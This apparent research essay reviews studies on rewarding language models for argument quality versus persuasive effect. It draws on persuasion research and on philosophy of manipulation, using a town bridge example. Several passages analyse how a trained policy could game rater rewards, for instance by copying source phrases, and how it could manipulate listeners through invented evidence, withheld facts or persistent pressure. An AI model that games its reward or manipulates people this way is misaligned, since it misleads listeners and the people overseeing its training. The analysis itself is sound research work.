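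But it is easy to make an argument valid by adding a premise. The report's example is an argument that wealthy donors are gaining power over elections. The informal version has two premises, and the formal version adds a third, which is in effect that if the first two are true, the conclusion is too. In the same way, anyone could make the bridge argument valid by adding "if two of the six supports are corroded, the town should replace the bridge". The whole dispute is then about whether that premise is true, which a logic checker can't assess.

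In *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2025), Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona rewarded the use of evidence instead. They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on several tasks in scientific argumentation, including writing authors' replies to peer reviewers. The models first copied worked examples and then went through reinforcement learning with a composite reward:

r = (weighted sum of correctness, faithfulness, attribution and format) × gate

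Faithfulness measures whether the reasoning is consistent with the source and the answer. Attribution is the share of the reasoning that a program can trace to the source text. The gate is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks when the reasoning is short or overlaps little with the source, so a correct answer isn't enough by itself. However, under the published formula, if the reasoning is long enough, having no overlap with the source only halves the reward.

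The attribution score applies to the model's reasoning, not to the reply a reviewer would read. A policy could raise it by copying phrases from the paper, whether or not those phrases answered the objection. The correctness score for replies measured overlap in word sequences with the real authors' reply, so a better argument in different words would score badly.

The researchers retrained the smaller model without each component in turn to see what that component contributed. Dropping attribution raised the overlap with real replies from 14.8 to 19.5 out of 100. Accuracy on a separate task, deciding whether a piece of evidence supports or refutes a claim, fell from 69% to 43%. Rewarding attribution seems to have helped the model read evidence but made its replies less like human ones. Nobody rated the replies, so they may have been worse arguments or only worded differently. In the main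 training run, the smaller model's overlap was 20.5 after copying examples and 20.2 after reinforcement learning, so its progress on replies came from the examples, not the reward.

In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) reward arguments that lead to the correct verdict on a factual claim. One language model writes arguments for and against the claim, and another gives each argument a strength between 0 and 1. A fixed formula combines these into a strength v for the claim. The verdict is "false" if v is at most 1/3, "true" if it is at least 2/3, and "uncertain" in between.

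The correct verdict earns 100, and the reward falls as v moves away from the correct range. For a true claim with v below 2/3, it is

r = 200 · v / (2/3) − 100

A strength of 0.5 therefore earns 50, and a strength of 0 earns −100.

This is closer to an effect reward than it may look, because v acts much like a listener's belief and the reward depends on v's final value. But the target is the truth instead of an assigned side, so making a false claim look strong doesn't increase the policy's reward. A bad argument for a true claim still gets the same reward as a good one if the scoring model gives both the same strength, and nothing in the system checks the arguments against a source.

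Training the model that writes the arguments improved accuracy only slightly, from 58.5% to 59.1% on one set of 750 claims and from 40.6% to 42.6%, averaged across the three verdicts, on 1,746 real-world claims. Training the scoring model instead raised accuracy to 67.7% and 46.0%, and training both was slightly worse than training the scoring model alone. Most of the benefit therefore came from weighing the arguments better rather than writing better ones.

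The method also needs a correct verdict as a target. Freedman and colleagues removed statements of opinion from one source of their test claims, for example by excluding anything that contained "should". This would have excluded "The town should replace its bridge" and most of what people try to persuade each other of. They left human evaluation of the arguments to future work.

### When the score includes persuasiveness

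*Dancing in Chains* (He, Lyu and Fung, 2026) presents RebuttalAgent, which also drafts replies to peer reviewers, but its quality score explicitly includes persuasiveness. The model first writes an analysis of the reviewer's stance, attitude, main concern and expertise, then a strategy, and finally the reply.

During reinforcement learning, most of the reward comes from a copy of the model saved before this stage. The copy scores the analysis and strategy, the reply, and how far the reply differs from stock phrases, while a program checks the format. The reply's score covers persuasiveness, clarity and correct use of evidence, so it depends partly on the copy's guess about how the reply would affect the listener. The reward also favors an accurate profile of the listener, which could help the model being trained answer her real concern or play on her biases.

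He and colleagues left out reviewers' comments that asked for new experiments, so that the model would not learn to invent results. The aim was to prevent this kind of fabrication rather than penalise it afterwards.

Three people with reviewing experience rated replies to 100 comments without knowing which system had written them. RebuttalAgent averaged 9.57 out of 10, compared with 8.50 for Qwen3-8B, the model it started from, and 9.26 for OpenAI's o3. On persuasiveness alone, RebuttalAgent scored 9.34 and Qwen3-8B scored 8.12. The persuasiveness scores are the raters' opinions, and the reviewers who wrote the comments did not take part, so the test can't show whether the replies would have changed those reviewers' minds.

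He and colleagues also trained a separate AI rater, Rebuttal-RM, which agreed with human ratings better than GPT-4.1 did (0.81 against 0.75, averaged over several measures). They then used each rater's scores as the reward, in place of the model's own scores. Rebuttal-RM rated the policy trained on its scores at 9.45, but people rated it at only 8.96. People gave 9.59 to the policy trained on GPT-4.1's scores, about the same as the self-scored version. With 100 comments and three raters, the gap is weak evidence, but it suggests that a rater's agreement with people on existing replies is a poor guide to how well its scores will work as a reward.

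Rebuttal-RM's training data also reflects real persuasion to a small degree. He and colleagues treated an author's reply as high quality if the reviewer later raised the paper's score, and then rated those replies by hand.

*ARGUS* (2026) describes a system that similarly combines criteria but doesn't train the model on the combined score. An AI rater scores each draft for persuasiveness, coherence, factual accuracy, alignment with values and rhetorical balance. The system revises the draft and keeps the version with the highest overall score. Unless accuracy is a hard requirement, a gain in persuasiveness can make up for a loss of accuracy in the overall score.

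### The missing comparison

Training made fallacies and uncivil language rarer, at least by the automatic measures, and people usually preferred the results. It's less clear that a policy learns to argue well in general. FIPO's gains were on a different type of fallacy when the topics changed, and the most civil rewrites were the least faithful to the original arguments.

None of these studies tested persuasion on a contested political or moral question by recording readers' opinions before and after reading. Such questions appear in the data, for example in a forum post on abortion, but only as text to generate or improve. None of the studies drew its raters from opposing sides either, unlike work on Community Notes, the crowd-written corrections on X.

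None of them trained the same model once on a quality reward and once on an effect reward, either. There is therefore no quality-reward equivalent of Hackenburg and colleagues' test of a belief-change reward model, and no estimate of how much persuasive power a model would lose if it were trained for quality instead of effect. Wei and colleagues' penalties reduced persuasive power, but they were added to an effect reward, and a model trained without that reward might behave differently. He and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison when they trained one model on three raters' scores, but all three raters scored the reply, and none of the scores depended on whether it persuaded a reviewer.

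## Whether quality ratings measure anything other than persuasive effect

If raters' quality scores are only good predictions of how much an argument will change the listener's belief, rewarding those scores still trains the model to persuade, using predicted rather than measured belief change. A quality reward is therefore worth using only if raters respond to something that belief change doesn't capture. Nobody has trained the same model on both quality ratings and measured belief change to compare the results, but other evidence bears on whether the two rewards would favour different arguments.

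Communication researchers have debated a closely related question since the early 2000s, mostly about anti-smoking advertisements and other health campaigns.

### When "strong" means "well received"

Argument quality and persuasive effect can coincide simply because researchers define quality by effect. In Petty and Cacioppo's theory of persuasion, the elaboration likelihood model, people who think hard about a message respond to the strength of its arguments, while others rely on cues such as the speaker's apparent expertise. To test the theory, researchers need strong and weak arguments, and O'Keefe (2003), in *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*, describes how they get them. One group rates a pool of arguments for persuasiveness. The researchers build one message from the highest-rated arguments and another from the lowest-rated, and a second group reports its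 thoughts while reading. A message counts as strong if it prompts mostly favourable thoughts and weak if it prompts mostly unfavourable ones.

O'Keefe calls this an effect-based definition, and it is nearly circular. Suppose researchers pretest arguments for replacing a town's bridge, and people react well to the false claim that all the neighbours have signed a petition, so they put that claim in the "strong" message. If that message changes more minds among attentive readers, it may seem that those readers respond to good reasoning, but nobody assessed the reasoning. The experiment has shown only that a message one group received favourably also persuaded another group.

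O'Keefe objects on practical grounds that a campaign designer who wants to know how to write a strong argument learns only to write one that people react well to. Some of the theory's proponents answer that they use strong and weak messages only to detect how carefully people are reading, since only careful readers respond differently to the two. That is a reasonable use, but proponents who defend the messages this way can't also claim to have measured quality.

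A reward model trained on arguments sorted this way would learn to predict favourable reactions, even if the dataset labelled them "argument quality". Rating scales can have the same problem. *Perceived effectiveness rating scales applied to insomnia help-seeking messages* lists seven components of the Perceived Argument Strength Scale, which is used in health research: believability, convincingness, importance, confidence, friends, positive thoughts and agreement. Believability roughly matches premise acceptability, but no component covers whether the premises support the conclusion. Developers tested the scale partly by comparing it with thought-listing, and *Perceived communication effectiveness in implementation strategies* reports strong agreement between the two. If thought-listing measures how favourably people react, their agreement suggests that the scale does too.

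O'Keefe wants researchers to define messages by their intrinsic features, such as whether they state a conclusion or acknowledge a counterargument. He concedes that features and readers' responses are hard to separate completely, because even what a message means depends partly on the reader. A rubric for a quality reward would include both intrinsic features and criteria that depend on the rater's response. Anyone can see whether an argument names a source, but deciding whether its premises are sufficient takes judgement, and a rater without a firm standard may just report how convinced she feels.

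### Predicting which message will persuade

When raters report how convincing an argument seems, a reward for quality becomes a reward for persuasive effect only if their impressions are accurate. Health campaigners have long relied on such impressions. In *Perceived Message Effectiveness Measures in Tobacco Education Campaigns*, Noar, Bell and colleagues (2018) define perceived message effectiveness as the target audience's ratings of a message's likely impact. Campaigns commonly use these ratings to choose between draft advertisements.

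O'Keefe's 2018 meta-analysis compared ratings of how persuasive people expected messages to be with how persuasive the messages actually were. In 151 pairs of messages from 35 studies, the message with the higher rating was also the more persuasive one 58% of the time. This was not significantly different from chance, although 58% would be about at the usual threshold for significance if the pairs were independent. The average correlation between the two rankings of messages was −0.05. O'Keefe concluded that message designers might as well stop asking people what they expect to be persuasive and measure the effect directly.

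Some of the failures may come from errors in measuring the effect. Suppose the difference between two messages corresponds to a correlation of 0.10, which is typical in this field, and 50 people see each message. The more persuasive message would then have the larger measured effect only about 84% of the time, so even perfect raters would appear wrong in 16% of pairs. But if that were the error rate for every pair, correcting for it would raise the 58% only to about 62%.

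The meta-analysis drew several replies. Noar and colleagues argued that its studies had too many problems of measurement and design to support O'Keefe's conclusion. They cited their own review of 75 tobacco studies, which found that researchers measured perceived effectiveness in very different ways. Cappella (2018) defended the ratings in *Perceived Message Effectiveness Meets the Requirements of a Reliable, Valid, and Efficient Measure of Persuasiveness*. The paper compared them with measurement in other sciences, where quite different tools can measure the same quantity, as a ruler and a laser both measure length.

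Defenders could also cite correlational evidence. A 2007 meta-analysis by Dillard, Weber and Vail found an average correlation of 0.41, across 40 cases, between people's ratings of messages and measures of persuasion such as their attitudes. In six studies that followed people after they saw tobacco education messages, ratings correlated at 0.26 with intentions to quit and at 0.20 with quitting behaviour.

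O'Keefe answered in 2019 that these correlations compare people, whereas a campaign designer needs to compare messages. He illustrated the difference with invented data. In this version of his example, five people see advertisement A and five others see advertisement B:

| | Each person's rating | Each person's persuasion score |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement A | 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 (mean 70) | 85, 75, 65, 55, 45 (mean 65) |
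| Advertisement B | 85, 75, 65, 55, 45 (mean 65) | 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 (mean 70) |

Across the ten people, ratings and persuasion correlate at 0.94. But advertisement A has the higher average rating and advertisement B is more persuasive, so anyone using the ratings to choose the more persuasive advertisement would pick the wrong one.

He also suggested why real data might look like this. A smoker who has already set a date for quitting may find an anti-smoking advertisement convincing, while a committed smoker finds it stupid. If only the first has quit six months later, the ratings will have predicted who quit even if the advertisement affected no one. In several studies, smokers who already wanted or planned to quit did rate anti-smoking messages more highly.

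O'Keefe's distinction between correlations across listeners and across messages matters for training a persuader, because the algorithm compares drafts written for the same listener. Differences between listeners don't help it choose a draft, so only the correlation across messages is relevant, and O'Keefe found almost none.

Some later evidence goes against O'Keefe. Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024) tested the link over time in a randomised trial, *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, which summarises the dispute, reports that vaping-prevention advertisements that participants rated as more persuasive at the start led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later. An earlier paper, *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or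 vice versa?*, also favoured the view that perceived effectiveness leads to actual effectiveness. But two of its datasets were single-occasion surveys of about 200 people each, and O'Keefe's objection would apply to any correlation across individuals in them.

The meta-analysis also does not rule out predicting a message's effect. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on measured changes in belief, and using it to choose replies made the open-source models more persuasive. People's opinions about what will persuade seem to be much less accurate.

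### How far this carries over to a quality reward

If raters are poor at forecasting persuasion, their scores can't be a very accurate substitute for it, which is mildly good news for a quality reward. But in most of these studies, people rated how persuasive a message was, and the raters were usually members of the target audience, occasionally experts on the subject. A quality reward differs on both counts because it needs outsiders to judge soundness.

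Ratings of an argument's soundness could predict persuasion better than direct forecasts of it, even though the raters aren't trying to predict it. This could happen if listeners respond to good reasons more than people expect them to.

A weak link between quality ratings and persuasive effect can matter more in training than in choosing an advertisement. A campaign designer who picks the better of two messages 58% of the time gains little over guessing. But a training run makes thousands of these comparisons, and a small bias in the same direction each time can add up. If raters reward vividness, for example, and vividness is slightly persuasive, training could make the model more vivid and therefore more persuasive, even though any single rating predicts persuasive effect poorly.

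The messages are another limitation. Many came from public-health campaigns, where pretesting is common, and they were very different from a chatbot's reply to one person's objections.

### Whether good arguments persuade less

Researchers can vary a feature of good argument and measure the effect on persuasion, rather than ask people for their impressions. O'Keefe's *Persuasive Success and Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) collects such experiments. He took his standards mainly from pragma-dialectics, a theory that treats argument as a discussion aimed at resolving a disagreement and sets rules for conducting it. For example, arguers should make their claim clear and defend it when challenged.

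The experiments mostly found that following these rules made arguments more persuasive, even though an explicit conclusion could seem pushy and each stated reason gives the listener something else to attack. In the table, a positive correlation means that the practice in the first column was more persuasive than the alternative.

| Practice | Alternative | Studies | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
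| Stating the conclusion | Leaving it unstated | 17 | 0.10 |
| Stating a specific conclusion | Stating a general one | 18 | 0.10 |
| Naming sources of information | Leaving them out | 13 | 0.07 |
| Spelling out the supporting argument | Leaving parts of it implicit | 18 | 0.14 |
| Raising objections and refuting them | Ignoring objections | 42 | 0.08 |
| Raising objections without refuting them | Ignoring objections | 65 | −0.05 |

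A persuader trained for quality might not lose much persuasive power, at least in this respect, because both kinds of reward would give it some reason to state the conclusion, explain the support and answer objections.

The last row is an exception. O'Keefe regards mentioning an objection without answering it as a failure to defend one's position, but perhaps not as bad as ignoring the objection. Yet ignoring it is slightly more persuasive on average. Suppose the resident correctly says that a new bridge would mean closing the road for a year. An honest reply might admit this drawback without trying to rebut it. On these averages, an effect reward would slightly favour not mentioning the closure, whereas a quality reward could be written to favour admitting it.

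The averages are also small. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices in message design, such as whether to tell a story or address both sides. The average correlation for a choice was typically about 0.10. If half of an audience would be persuaded overall, that is roughly the difference between persuading 55% with one version and 45% with the other. The expected range for a new study's result included both positive and negative values, so the option that persuades more on average can easily persuade less in a particular case.

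A quality reward would therefore often favour a different draft from the one that persuades the listener most, even if evaluators rated such features accurately. This is evidence against treating quality and persuasion rewards as the same thing.

It is weaker evidence that listeners reward soundness, because an unsound argument can have every feature in the table. A reply that cites an invented engineering survey could state its conclusion, name a source, lay out its premises and rebut the objection about cost. The experiments on naming sources mostly used sources that people would probably regard as good. The little research on poor sources had inconsistent results.

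O'Keefe also considers whether careful scrutiny favours better arguments. Many experiments have found that the advantage of high-quality arguments grows when people think harder about a message, for example because the topic affects them personally. A persuader with poor arguments therefore has a reason to discourage scrutiny. But these experiments come from research on the elaboration likelihood model, where "high-quality" often means that an argument did well in a pretest. O'Keefe acknowledges in passing that this definition raises complications. The result may only mean that readers who are paying attention react more like the pretest readers, whom the researchers had told to think about the message.

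### Outside raters and AI-written arguments

Some studies of AI persuasion use third-party raters, but those raters have tended to judge how persuasive an argument is instead of how sound it is. Much of this work draws on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. A poster who changes her mind awards a "delta" to the person who changed it, so the forum has a record of actual persuasion.

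OpenAI (2024) reported one such evaluation in the system card for its o1 model, a document on the model's capabilities and risks. OpenAI collected persuasive human replies from the forum as a baseline and had its models write replies to the same kind of post. In each of 3,000 evaluations, a human evaluator saw a post with one reply, from either a person or a model, and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI calculated the probability that a randomly chosen AI reply had a higher grade than a randomly chosen human one, and called this the model's percentile relative to humans.

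Ars Technica reported in *OpenAI: Our models are more persuasive than 82% of Reddit users* that GPT-3.5 ranked at the 38th percentile for persuasiveness, o1-mini at the 77th and o1 in the high 80s. These models are long out of date, but the method is still a useful example because the evaluators were outsiders, as they would be under a quality reward. They weren't asked whether the premises were true or the reasoning was good, and nobody asked the posters whether the AI's replies had changed their minds. The percentiles therefore measure only how persuasive outsiders thought the replies would be. OpenAI nevertheless described o1 as having "human-level persuasion capabilities" and rated its persuasion risk as medium.

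A percentile also doesn't measure how good the replies were in absolute terms. An AI reply graded 2 ranks above a human reply graded 1, even if neither is convincing.

In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) took 100 posts from the forum, each with a human reply that had earned a delta and a reply by GPT-3.5. Three crowd workers per post chose the reply they thought more likely to change the poster's view, and the majority chose GPT-3.5's in 83% of cases. The workers agreed well, with an alpha of 0.79, far above most of the figures for argument quality.

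In each of these pairs, the human reply came from someone who had changed the poster's mind. When a discussion ran over several comments, the researchers counted all of that person's earlier comments as successful, so some may have contributed little. Nobody can know whether GPT-3.5's reply would also have changed the poster's mind, because the posts dated from before 2016. The crowd workers may have been right to prefer GPT-3.5's reply, but their strong agreement doesn't show that they were, and there are some signs that they were responding to other things.

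The study gives little reason to take the workers' forecasts as measurements of persuasive effect. Workers tended to rate a reply as more persuasive when they agreed with it. On 42 of the posts, most workers agreed with only one of the two replies, and on 37 of those they also chose it as the more persuasive. The language models' replies also differed from the human replies that earned a delta. Human replies classified as conveying knowledge, or similarity to the poster, were more likely than others to earn one, and the three models conveyed both less often than the successful human replies did. Nearly all of the models' replies conveyed trust, often with a phrase like "I understand your perspective", but trust was one of the rarest features of the successful human replies. The study can't rule out that models persuade people in a different way from humans.

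Dönmez and Falenska also used automatic classifiers of argument quality, but only to choose which models to study. They chose by effectiveness and "impact", a measure of how much readers would like an argument. The scores for GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's replies to 50 posts differed significantly in cogency, reasonableness and overall quality, but not in effectiveness. Automatic scores can therefore separate quality from persuasiveness, even though human ratings of the two were strongly correlated in Wachsmuth and colleagues' data. Dönmez and Falenska did not check any of the classifiers' scores against changes of opinion.

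AI raters seem to have trouble with the forecasting task too. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) gave language models a forum post and a reply, and told them to predict, as impartial observers, whether the poster had awarded a delta. Their predictions agreed only slightly with the posters' decisions. Since the models were told to predict the change of mind itself, the failure can't be explained by their judging quality instead.

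### Differing from effect without tracking soundness

Most of this evidence suggests that raters' scores and persuasive effect are different quantities. That answers the objection that rewarding quality is the same as rewarding persuasive effect, but it doesn't show that the scores measure soundness, since random scores would also be unrelated to persuasion.

A little arithmetic shows how much room is left. Let a be the correlation between ratings and effect, and b the correlation between soundness and effect, across a set of arguments. The correlation between ratings and soundness must then lie in the range

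ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Nobody has a good estimate of b, but suppose it is 0.10, like the typical figure for features of good argument. If ratings are unrelated to effect (a = 0), their correlation with soundness could be anywhere from −0.995 to 0.995. If ratings track effect very closely (a = 0.9), their correlation with soundness is at most about 0.52. A close match with effect would therefore limit how well the ratings could measure soundness, but a designer who found no match would learn almost nothing about how well they do.

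Differences between quality ratings and persuasive effect could reflect good judgement, but also the rater's own opinion of the conclusion, a preference for polite and fluent writing, or inconsistent rating. Averaging over more raters would reduce only the inconsistency, not a preference that most raters share, such as the one for GPT-3.5's replies.

A direct test would need arguments whose soundness the researchers know. They could write two versions of a reply about the bridge, one citing the real inspection report and the other an invented survey, and keep the length, tone and apparent strength of the evidence the same. Outside raters would score both versions, and listeners would record their beliefs before and after reading one of them. If the invented survey moved listeners as much but received lower scores, the raters would be detecting a difference in soundness that an effect reward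 doesn't reflect. If the scores were the same, the quality reward would reinforce the invention as much as an effect reward does, even if the ratings predicted persuasion poorly in general.

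## Whether the new reward aims at reasons instead of effect

Suppose the raters catch invented surveys, ignore a confident tone, and give high scores only to sound arguments. (How a policy might fool real raters is a separate problem.) Tricks would then not increase the AI's reward, so the simplest objection to optimised persuasion would no longer apply. But the AI could still mistreat its listeners, because people can use good arguments to mislead, badger or take advantage of each other.

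Much of the disagreement comes from confusing what the training selects for, what the trained model aims at, and what the deployer (the company, campaign or agency using the AI) intends. Changing the reward changes what the training selects for. Replies now become more common because raters score them highly rather than because they change listeners' minds.

Rewarding a model for argument quality may not give it the aim of informing people, if a language model has aims at all. A model that reliably presents good reasons might have learned to inform people, to please raters, or to win listeners over by the method that training happened to favour. These aims would produce much the same replies during training but might lead to different ones later, when nobody is scoring. Researchers who have trained models on argument quality measured what the models wrote, which isn't enough to distinguish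 these possibilities. The deployer may still want people to change their minds, just as it did before.

### Indifference to reasons

The best philosophical case for a quality reward comes from an account of manipulation that focuses on how the manipulator chooses a method. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, called manipulation careless influence. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, renamed this carelessness "indifference" because "careless" suggests laziness, and many manipulators plan meticulously. On this account, manipulators choose whatever method will get the result they want, without caring whether it reveals reasons to the person they are influencing.

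The account therefore doesn't depend on whether the method uses emotion, or even whether the reasons are bad. Klenk borrows an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a politician gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks such arguments will win the election. On Klenk's view, she is still manipulating the voters, because she would have used another method if it had worked better.

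Klenk's account also doesn't require anyone to have bad intentions. It can be applied to software because Klenk asks what function explains the influence. YouTube's "watch next" system selects an extremist video if it keeps people watching, whether or not the video gives them a reason to watch it. An effect reward works the same way, but selects for belief change instead of viewing time.

Take two residents who are undecided about the bridge, and two draft replies. The numbers are invented.

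| Draft reply | Predicted shift, first resident | Predicted shift, second resident | Raters' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the inspection report | 15 | 9 | 0.8 |
| Falsely claims the neighbours have signed | 6 | 14 | 0.1 |

A system that selects for effect sends the inspection report to the first resident and the false claim to the second, while one that selects for quality sends both of them the report. The first resident gets the same honest reply from both systems, but on Klenk's account the effect-based system manipulates her too, because it chose the report for its 15 points and would have sent her the false claim if that had scored 16.

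The argument for a quality reward holds even if good arguments usually persuade best and the two rewards mostly pick the same drafts. As a first idea for applying his account, Klenk suggests comparing the method someone chose with the one they would have chosen if they had aimed to reveal reasons. Best-of-n sampling makes this comparison unusually easy, because a researcher can score the same drafts with an effect-based and a quality-based reward model and see where their choices differ.

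Klenk's criterion is about revealing reasons *to the target*, but raters who confirm that an argument contains good reasons haven't confirmed that the target can see them. Klenk also leaves open what revealing a reason involves, and admits that the account needs to avoid classing too many generative AI systems as manipulative. Plenty of harmless influence, such as a joke to calm a nervous patient, doesn't work by revealing reasons. Anyone who rejects the account as too broad will need another reason to prefer the quality reward.

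### What rival accounts imply

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts of manipulation into three rough groups, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Klenk's account fits none of them neatly. The encyclopedia presents it as a view about the manipulator's mindset, somewhat similar to the trickery accounts. That reading is hard to apply to an AI, which may not have a mindset. Klenk's own description in terms of functions avoids this problem.

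If bypassing reason means working like hypnosis or an imagined all-powerful subliminal advertisement, a written argument hardly ever bypasses reason. The false claim about the petition wouldn't count as manipulation, since the resident reads it and thinks about it. Neither reward would then produce much manipulation, but this mostly shows that the definition is too narrow. According to the encyclopedia, it would also exclude guilt trips and emotional blackmail.

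On a looser version, manipulation is influence hidden from the listener's conscious reasoning. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Good raters would mark down a reply that played on a resident's loneliness, but the influence would still be covert if she didn't know she was talking to an AI with a side to argue. Telling her would fix that, and it would help just as much if the AI were rewarded for effect. Klenk rejects the hidden-influence view because some manipulation, such as guilt trips, is overt.

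Gorin's account of manipulation is the most favourable to a quality reward. It defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and raters who score reasons well make the selection track them. The encyclopedia raises the concern that there are many notions of a reason, and whoever writes the raters' guidelines has to choose among them. A new bridge may be best for the town but bad for a resident who is about to sell her house next to the building site. The raters need to know whether to score reasons for the town or reasons for her.

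On trickery accounts, the manipulator induces a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief. Raters who check premises guard against false beliefs, but the fault can also lie in attention or emotion. A reply containing only accurate facts about corrosion could leave the resident far more frightened of a collapse than the risk warrants, and a rater who checks each fact separately might not notice.

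Philosophers in this group also disagree about whether the influencer must regard the reason as bad or the reason must actually be bad. The first test is hard to apply to a language model, but raters can judge whether a reason is bad without knowing what the model believes.

Pressure is different again, because it may only show over a whole conversation. A rater can penalise a threat in a single message, but nagging consists of repetition, and the twentieth courteous, well-sourced reply may score as highly as the first. The encyclopedia describes it as excessive, but apparently not manipulative, to keep offering rational arguments to someone who has made it clear that the arguments are unwelcome. An AI trained for argument quality could therefore pester people without counting as manipulative.

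Some philosophers, including Anne Barnhill, doubt that any definition of manipulation will cover all these cases. Barnhill argues that in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition often matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the charge of manipulation and asking whether that feature is a problem. This is good advice for a reward designer. Ordinary quality criteria can cover false premises, bad inferences and threats, because these are visible in the message, but concealment and persistence need their own criteria.

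### Arguing for an assigned side

A quality reward determines how the AI argues, but someone else has already decided what it argues for. Write X for the assigned conclusion and A(X) for all the replies that argue for X. A perfectly trained policy sends

a* = the reply in A(X) with the highest q(c, a)

where q is the raters' score and c is the conversation, as before. Quality decides which member of A(X) the listener reads. It has no influence on X. If opponents of the new bridge hired the same AI, it would search the arguments on their side just as thoroughly.

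This weakens the case from Klenk's account. The AI cited the corrosion report and not the engineer's estimate for a cheap repair because the report supports a new bridge and the estimate doesn't. Reasons explain how the AI chose among arguments for the bridge, but the listener sees only evidence for the bridge because the AI was assigned that side.

Having a settled conclusion isn't necessarily a fault. Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, point out that all persuasion favours one view over another. In their example, a climate expert presents the evidence on both sides to a sceptic, confident that its weight will be enough to persuade them. A settled conclusion becomes a problem when the best-looking case for it depends on leaving something out.

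Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, examines a sympathetic case of withholding facts. Anna is arguing with Bob about abortion. She knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably count against her position, but she leaves them out because she thinks they would mislead him. Everything she says is accurate, and she sincerely believes her conclusion.

Breakey calls this rational manipulation and gives it five conditions. The persuader is trying to persuade a listener of X, believes X is true and justified, knows a fact that the listener might take as important evidence against X, and deliberately withholds that fact for fear that it will mislead. The listener, in turn, has no compelling reason to expect the persuader to withhold it.

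Breakey argues that when Anna screens the evidence Bob hears, she wrongs him in several ways. Bob agreed to a discussion, and would hardly have done so if he had known she was screening the evidence. She also treats him as someone who can't be trusted to weigh a fact for himself, and takes over a judgement that was his to make. On a more practical level, Breakey adds that a belief reached without hearing the other side is vulnerable when the missing evidence turns up. Measuring belief at the end of the conversation would miss this vulnerability.

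The philosopher Stephen John has argued that laypeople have an idealised picture of science, so full openness about how researchers work can make them doubt well-established findings such as global warming. On that view, a climate chatbot should sometimes withhold true information because its listeners will end up with more accurate beliefs. Breakey replies that this treats people's beliefs as a means to an end, and that good consequences don't ordinarily justify overriding someone's consent. He allows that rare and urgent cases may be exceptions.

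An AI assigned a side doesn't fit Breakey's conditions exactly, because it may have no views and so may not believe the conclusion it argues for. But Breakey says explicitly that failing to meet one of the conditions doesn't make an argument permissible, and withholding evidence seems no better when the persuader has no opinion about whether the conclusion is right.

The condition about expectations matters more. Breakey exempts known advocates, such as lawyers, politicians and salespeople, because their listeners know to look elsewhere for the other side. An AI that says at the start that the bridge campaign has assigned it to argue for a new bridge could reasonably claim the same exemption. But many people use chatbots as neutral assistants, and a brief label may not outweigh that expectation. Breakey's closest example is a best friend who sells cars. You might expect her to tell you what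 she knows about a car's faults even though you know what her job is.

He also accepts that nobody has room to mention everything, and that giving one's best points first isn't manipulation. This excuse is weaker in a long discussion, where there are many chances to raise the awkward fact, so a chatbot that is still replying after twenty turns can't really use it.

The obvious fix is to have raters score how well a message handles contrary evidence. They can't tell from the message alone what it leaves out, so someone has to give them a list of the important facts on both sides before they start.

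Suppose the rubric gives 3 points for stating the strongest fact against X and 3 points for giving sufficient support. If mentioning the cheap repair makes the support look insufficient, the honest reply gains 3 points and loses 3, so the policy has no incentive to mention it. A better instruction is to judge sufficiency in light of every fact on the list, whether or not the reply mentions it. The sufficiency score is then the same either way, so mentioning the repair gains the full 3 points.

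Under this instruction, every argument for a new bridge will score badly when the evidence favours repair, as it should. But an algorithm that compares replies within a group, such as GRPO, will still reinforce the least bad of those arguments. To avoid that, the designer has to let the AI concede and score fair concessions well, which means the AI is no longer a dependable advocate for whoever assigned the side. I don't see how one reward can both avoid reinforcing bad arguments and produce a dependable advocate. A deployer who insists on dependable advocacy therefore accepts that the AI will sometimes argue well for the wrong conclusion.

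### When giving good reasons wrongs someone

Mitchell and Douglas go further than Breakey and argue that rational persuasion in its purest form can be wrong. On their deliberately strict definition, A rationally persuades B to adopt an attitude if A gets B to adopt it only by giving B reasons, B adopts it on the basis of those reasons, and A intends all of this. A reason must be a fact that actually counts in favour of the attitude, so an invented survey doesn't qualify.

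Mitchell and Douglas then list features that make influence wrong in other settings. The influence may interfere with someone's autonomy, lead her into a mistake, treat her as less than an equal, or harm her, or the influencer may have no standing to influence her that way. Each feature makes an act wrong unless something outweighs it. They look for cases that meet the strict definition and have at least one of these features, and these cases make good tests for a quality reward.

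In the simplest example, Charles wants to know whether the corner shop is open. Daphne has just seen that it is closed, but she wants him to think it is open. She tells him that the shop is normally open at this time, that the opening hours on the sign in its window include the current hour, that it is a weekday, and that none of the regular customers he has met today mentioned a closure. All of this is true and is evidence that the shop is open.

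Daphne's argument would score well on a typical rubric. The premises are true and relevant, and they are probably sufficient for anyone who hasn't walked past the shop. Only a rater who knows what Daphne saw can mark her down. This is a strong reason to make raters judge an argument against all the available evidence. It also means a policy with private information could mislead people without failing any check on what it said.

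Another case is a politician who talks about jobs in a town hit by recession and about gay rights to a gay and lesbian group, and avoids telling either audience about policies that would lose him its votes. The philosopher Claudia Mills had defended him, arguing that no speech can cover everything. Mitchell and Douglas answer that he chooses topics by what will get him elected, not by what each audience cares about most.

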